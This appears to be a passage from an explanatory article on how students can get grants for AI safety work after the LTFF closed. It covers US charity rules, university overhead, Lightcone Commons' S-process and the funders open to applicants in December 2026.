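US law allows charities to make grants to individuals, but makes this harder than giving to another charity. A private foundation needs the IRS to approve its selection procedure before it makes grants for study or travel. Many wealthy donors give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants, and the law imposes a tax penalty on grants from these accounts to individuals. Public charities have more freedom, but they must be able to show that a grant served a charitable purpose, which is harder for private study than for a project with a published result.

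A common solution is a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives a grant on someone's behalf, takes legal responsibility for it and usually keeps a fee of 5% to 10%. Liron Shapira (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI risk, says he signed up with Manifund as his sponsor in about an hour. However, Lightcone Commons, the platform distributing much of the LTFF's remaining money, warns applicants in Russia and India that it has found sending money there practically impossible.

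### Paying through a university

A funder can avoid most of this by paying a university, which already has a payroll and staff who deal with tax and visas, but the university will add its indirect costs to the grant. American universities negotiate a rate with the government for federal grants, and many of those rates are above 50%. In February 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried to cap these rates at 15%, but the courts blocked the cap. The NIH put the average rate at 27% to 28% and mentioned Harvard's rate of 69%. The table shows several rates applied to $15,000 of support for a student.

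| Indirect cost rate | Cost to the funder |
|---|---|
| None (paid to the student) | $15,000 |
| 10% (the most the LTFF would pay) | $16,500 |
| 15% (the proposed federal cap) | $17,250 |
| 50% | $22,500 |
| 69% (Harvard, 2025) | $25,350 |

At 50%, the extra $7,500 would pay for most of another median doctoral grant. The money helps pay for buildings, libraries and administrators, but a small funder would seldom choose to spend it that way.

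How much overhead a university charges depends on how it classifies the payment. US federal rules exclude tuition, scholarships and fellowships from the amount on which a university charges overhead. A $15,000 grant may therefore incur full overhead if it is paid as a research assistant's wages and none if it is paid as a fellowship. Many universities also accept a charity's lower overhead rate if the charity applies it to everyone it funds. These arrangements can save thousands of dollars, but somebody has to negotiate them, which adds to the time a small grant takes.

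### Why the LTFF closed

Caleb Parikh and the other managers decided in 2026 to step back from the fund. Speaking only for himself, Parikh gave three main reasons: full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop the judgement he thought the field most needed, the managers had other work that he thought would often do more good, and many of the grants were legally complex.

He didn't think a shortage of evaluators' hours was the main obstacle to spending money well on AI safety. According to EA Funds, he cared more about whether the field could notice important ideas that others had overlooked, and he doubted that full-time grantmakers were well placed to do that, because they spend little time on research or on building organisations. But he also thought small grants benefit greatly from dedicated staff who can get through many applications and work closely with the people who make the payments.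 The LTFF's part-time managers knew the field well but had too few hours.

Many of the grants that excited Parikh most also created the most legal risk for CEA, including grants to individuals and companies and grants for work close to politics. These grants took disproportionate time, and Parikh limited what he would consider to what CEA could handle. He called this a reasonable trade for CEA, but not one he wanted to make. EA Funds and CEA say they are improving the process for the new fund, which can still make such grants.

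Other funders have set up large AI safety programmes since the LTFF began, but these don't necessarily offer small grants to students. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million for projects ranging from credits for using AI models to new organisations, but it was a single call with a closing date. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Both added a great deal of money to the field, but neither took requests for amounts like $8,900 on an ongoing basis. Parikh supported the new fund partly because it would keep taking small requests from anyone.

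The LTFF had about $3.7 million left, enough for seven and a half months at its 2023–24 rate of spending. It planned to give about $0.9 million of this to the Transformative AI Fund. The LTFF's managers would direct up to about $2.8 million through their normal process for existing applicants and through Lightcone Commons. Lightcone Commons listed the LTFF's contribution as about $2 million, which would leave roughly $0.8 million for the normal process.

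This arrangement involves conflicts of interest. The fund was sending money to a platform built by one of its own managers, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone waived its 5% fee on the contribution, worth about $100,000. A commenter on the announcement welcomed the waiver but thought favouritism mattered more than fees. The commenter expected that, in such a small field, much of the money would go to friends and former colleagues of the people allocating it, and considered this unavoidable but worth admitting.

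### How Lightcone Commons divides the money

Lightcone Commons uses the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund used before it. The S stands for simulation, because the software lets people see where the money would go under different choices, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained. On the new platform it works like this:

1. Applicants answer four questions, about what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved and practical details. They can edit their answers later. Evaluators may also recommend people who haven't applied.
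2. Each evaluator puts projects in order and decides how much each should receive before the next one becomes an equally good use of money.
3. Each funder does the same with evaluators, choosing whose rankings to follow and with how much money. Funders can also rank projects themselves.
4. The software calculates who would pay for what. If several people back the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets.
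5. Funders look at the result and may change their budgets or rankings, and then everyone else can respond. The round ends when all the funders approve. They promise to pay within two months, and the platform bars any funder who doesn't.

Suppose one funder is giving away $9 million and another $1 million, and both want to give a student $20,000. The first has 90% of their combined money, so it pays $18,000 and the second pays $2,000. If the smaller funder thinks the student should get $30,000, the two split the first $20,000 as before. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $10,000 alone, bringing its total to $12,000.

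The larger funder could save $18,000 by leaving the student out of its ranking and hoping the smaller one pays the whole amount. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that people can game the system to some extent but thinks the others would notice, which would defeat the purpose. That is a good safeguard for a $2 million grant to a well-known organisation, but nobody is likely to notice one student missing from a long list, though there is also less to gain.

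In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's version, evaluators called recommenders give more detail, specifying how much good each additional dollar would do for each application. For a student with no summer income, the first $8,000 might do a great deal of good and the next $8,000 very little. The software then lets the recommenders take turns allocating money, each giving to the application where they think the next dollar would do the most good.

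Lightcone Commons suits unusual applicants because a student needs only one evaluator with enough money behind them, and no other evaluator or funder can block the grant. The LTFF also tended to approve grants that one manager loved. But Lightcone Commons doesn't require its evaluators to read every application, so an unknown student may get little attention.

The fees give evaluators a reason to concentrate on large grants. An evaluator receives 2% of the money that funders direct through them, which is $400 for a $20,000 grant and $10,000 for a $500,000 one. If each takes ten hours to investigate, the first pays $40 an hour and the second $1,000. The platform charges another 3%, so the combined fees cover the estimated $1,500 cost of making an LTFF grant only when the grant is at least $30,000. Fees from larger grants therefore have to subsidise those below that size, unless the software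 makes small grants much cheaper to handle.

In the summer the tentative list of funders for the first round came to about $24 million. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others matched it, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. The LTFF and the ARM Fund each planned about $2 million, and the rest came from smaller or anonymous donors. If every funder backed the same $20,000 student grant, the LTFF would pay about $1,650 of it. The LTFF can therefore fund more grants with the same money, but only when other funders agree with its managers.

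By mid-November Lightcone Commons had decided its first round.

### Are organisations scarcer than people?

The Transformative AI Fund began with about $1 million, enough for 26 grants of the LTFF's average size. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs it full-time, and Parikh advises it.

EA Funds bases its strategy on an expected rise in donations. It cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. It argues that the field couldn't use that much well, because it has too few organisations that can hire people and run projects. Fellowships, courses and upskilling grants already help people enter the field, but much less exists to help them start projects or organisations. Founders are scarce too, though the number of people who try depends partly on the risk. Someone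 with a safe job may not want to spend months looking for money, and a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot goes ahead. Organisations take time to build, so EA Funds wants to start before the money arrives.

This is also why it promises quick decisions. Applicants who wait too long might choose "safer options, e.g., pursuing a PhD", or take a secure job where they may do less good. This reasoning makes sense for someone with a working prototype and a possible co-founder, who would lose several years by going back to university, but it applies poorly to many LTFF grantees. For example, Adam Gleave funded Benedikt Hoeltgen's ten months of research partly to help him get into a good PhD programme.

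New organisations need staff as well as founders. If ten organisations hire five researchers each from existing groups, the field gains offices and perhaps better management, but no researchers. EA Funds could reply that the field is short of jobs. Joseph Bloom did independent research partly because jobs at safety organisations were so competitive, and MATS had far more qualified applicants than places. This is good evidence that junior posts are scarce, but weaker evidence about whether there are enough people who can lead a research team. Such people usually need years of experience, often including a doctorate.

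Students are also cheaper to fund, because a university or government already pays most of a doctoral student's costs. A grant of a few thousand dollars can support a student's work, and a grant that buys a student out of teaching ends with the semester. A new organisation usually has to raise all of its money from donors, and it needs more every year. If a $25,000 pilot succeeds, the next request may be for $300,000.

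Individuals can also work on questions that no organisation would hire them to study. Alexander Turner spent years on a line of research that Habryka doubted, and Habryka eventually counted the grants among the fund's best. An employer with a research agenda might have moved Turner onto something else. But a good organisation would reduce the drift and isolation that the LTFF's managers worried about in independent research.

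A discouraging example comes from outside AI safety. Balsa Research, a small think tank that Mowshowitz founded, campaigns against the Jones Act, an American law that restricts which ships can carry goods between US ports. It gave about $60,000 to two teams of academic researchers, and neither had produced meaningful results by December 2026. In a letter included in *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026), Balsa's Jennifer Chen says that economics students at prestigious universities have so many options that one more source of money doesn't influence them much. Balsa now does more of its research itself.

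Two teams are too few to prove much, and Balsa was trying to persuade academics to study its own topic, while most LTFF applicants already had a topic they cared about. The example is therefore better evidence against paying students to change subject than against paying them to continue. But a grant makes the least difference to students who would continue anyway, as Gleave said about top-ups.

EA Funds' argument is strongest for funding founders who can't start without money, and weaker as a reason to stop funding students. A $100,000 grant to a new organisation is as much money as 11 median doctoral grants. Which is better depends on how often new organisations succeed and how much difference each student grant makes, and nobody has measured either well. EA Funds' new *Transformative AI Fund* doesn't exclude students. It lists individuals among those it supports and training for researchers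 among its purposes.

The new fund does not appear to have published the first of its promised quarterly reports by early December, so there are no figures yet for how much it has given to students or how quickly it responds to their applications. The reports are meant to break grants down by subject and size and to explain a representative selection of them. Unless they also identify grants to students, outsiders will again have to count those grants from one-line descriptions. Grants that the fund agrees to keep private will appear only in the totals.

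### What a student can apply for in December 2026

A student can now apply to at least three funders that give grants to individuals. They differ most in grant size and how quickly they decide.

| Funder | Size of grant | Conditions | When a December applicant would hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000–$150,000, rarely over $300,000 | Work related to advanced AI | No stated response time |
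| Lightcone Commons | No standard size | Open to individuals in most countries | Around late April 2027, or sooner through a direct grant |
| Manifund's regrantors | About $15,000 on average | A public proposal | Whenever a regrantor decides |

The Transformative AI Fund is the nearest replacement for the LTFF, but at least half of the LTFF's doctoral grants in 2022–23 were below the new fund's usual minimum of $10,000. A student who needs $2,500 for a computer could still ask, but such a small request would probably be unusual. EA Funds has warned that replies will be slower in the fund's first few months.

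Lightcone Commons accepts applications at any time but closes each round two months before it announces the results. It planned to announce the second round around 23 January 2027, so a December application would probably fall into the third round, with results in late April. Most American universities give applicants until 15 April to accept an offer of PhD funding, so a student whose decision depended on the grant would get the result about a week too late.

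A direct grantor, someone a funder has given a budget to spend without waiting for the round, can pay some applicants sooner. Suppose a grantor gives a student $10,000 in January and the student wins $25,000 in the April round. The first $10,000 of the award repays the grantor, and the student receives the other $15,000. If the student wins nothing, the grantor's budget doesn't get the $10,000 back, so grantors have a reason to choose students whom the other evaluators will also like.

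The platform checks whether an individual's work counts as charitable and, if so, provides fiscal sponsorship, so a student doesn't have to find a sponsor. If the work doesn't count, the student can still get money from funders who aren't limited to charitable grants. Privacy is more of a concern because, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, funders, evaluators and direct grantors can all see an application by default, and they may show it to outside referees. Funders can also publish their grants. Students who would rather their department didn't know, as may have been true of some of the LTFF's anonymous grantees, should ask about this before applying. Applicants can leave sensitive details off the form and ask evaluators to contact them for those.

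Manifund's regrantors are the best match for small requests. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants worth $5.1 million, made by 22 regrantors to 201 projects. The average grant is about $15,400, but that includes a few large ones, such as $200,000 to the research group Forethought, so the typical grant is probably smaller. A regrantor can decide alone, without waiting for a committee. But a student first has to interest a regrantor, and a public proposal can raise no money, as happened with Dhruvin Patel's request for travel money.

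The Survival and Flourishing Fund is harder for a student to use. It expected to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, but the deadline for the main round was 22 April, and individuals need a fiscal sponsor. It also has a rolling application, which automatically requests a speculation grant. These grants are smaller and faster, and each comes from one of about 40 people. Shapira, a recommender in the 2026 round, estimates that each of the 40 has a budget of around $250,000. The fund guarantees consideration in a later round only to applications that have received a speculation grant, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. A student who can't interest any of the 40 therefore has little chance of reaching the main round.

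Several other options have closed for the year. The Foresight Institute's deadline was 31 October, and the Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowship has usually closed in November. Students who need only compute and work with open-weight models can look at credit schemes such as Thinking Machines Lab's.
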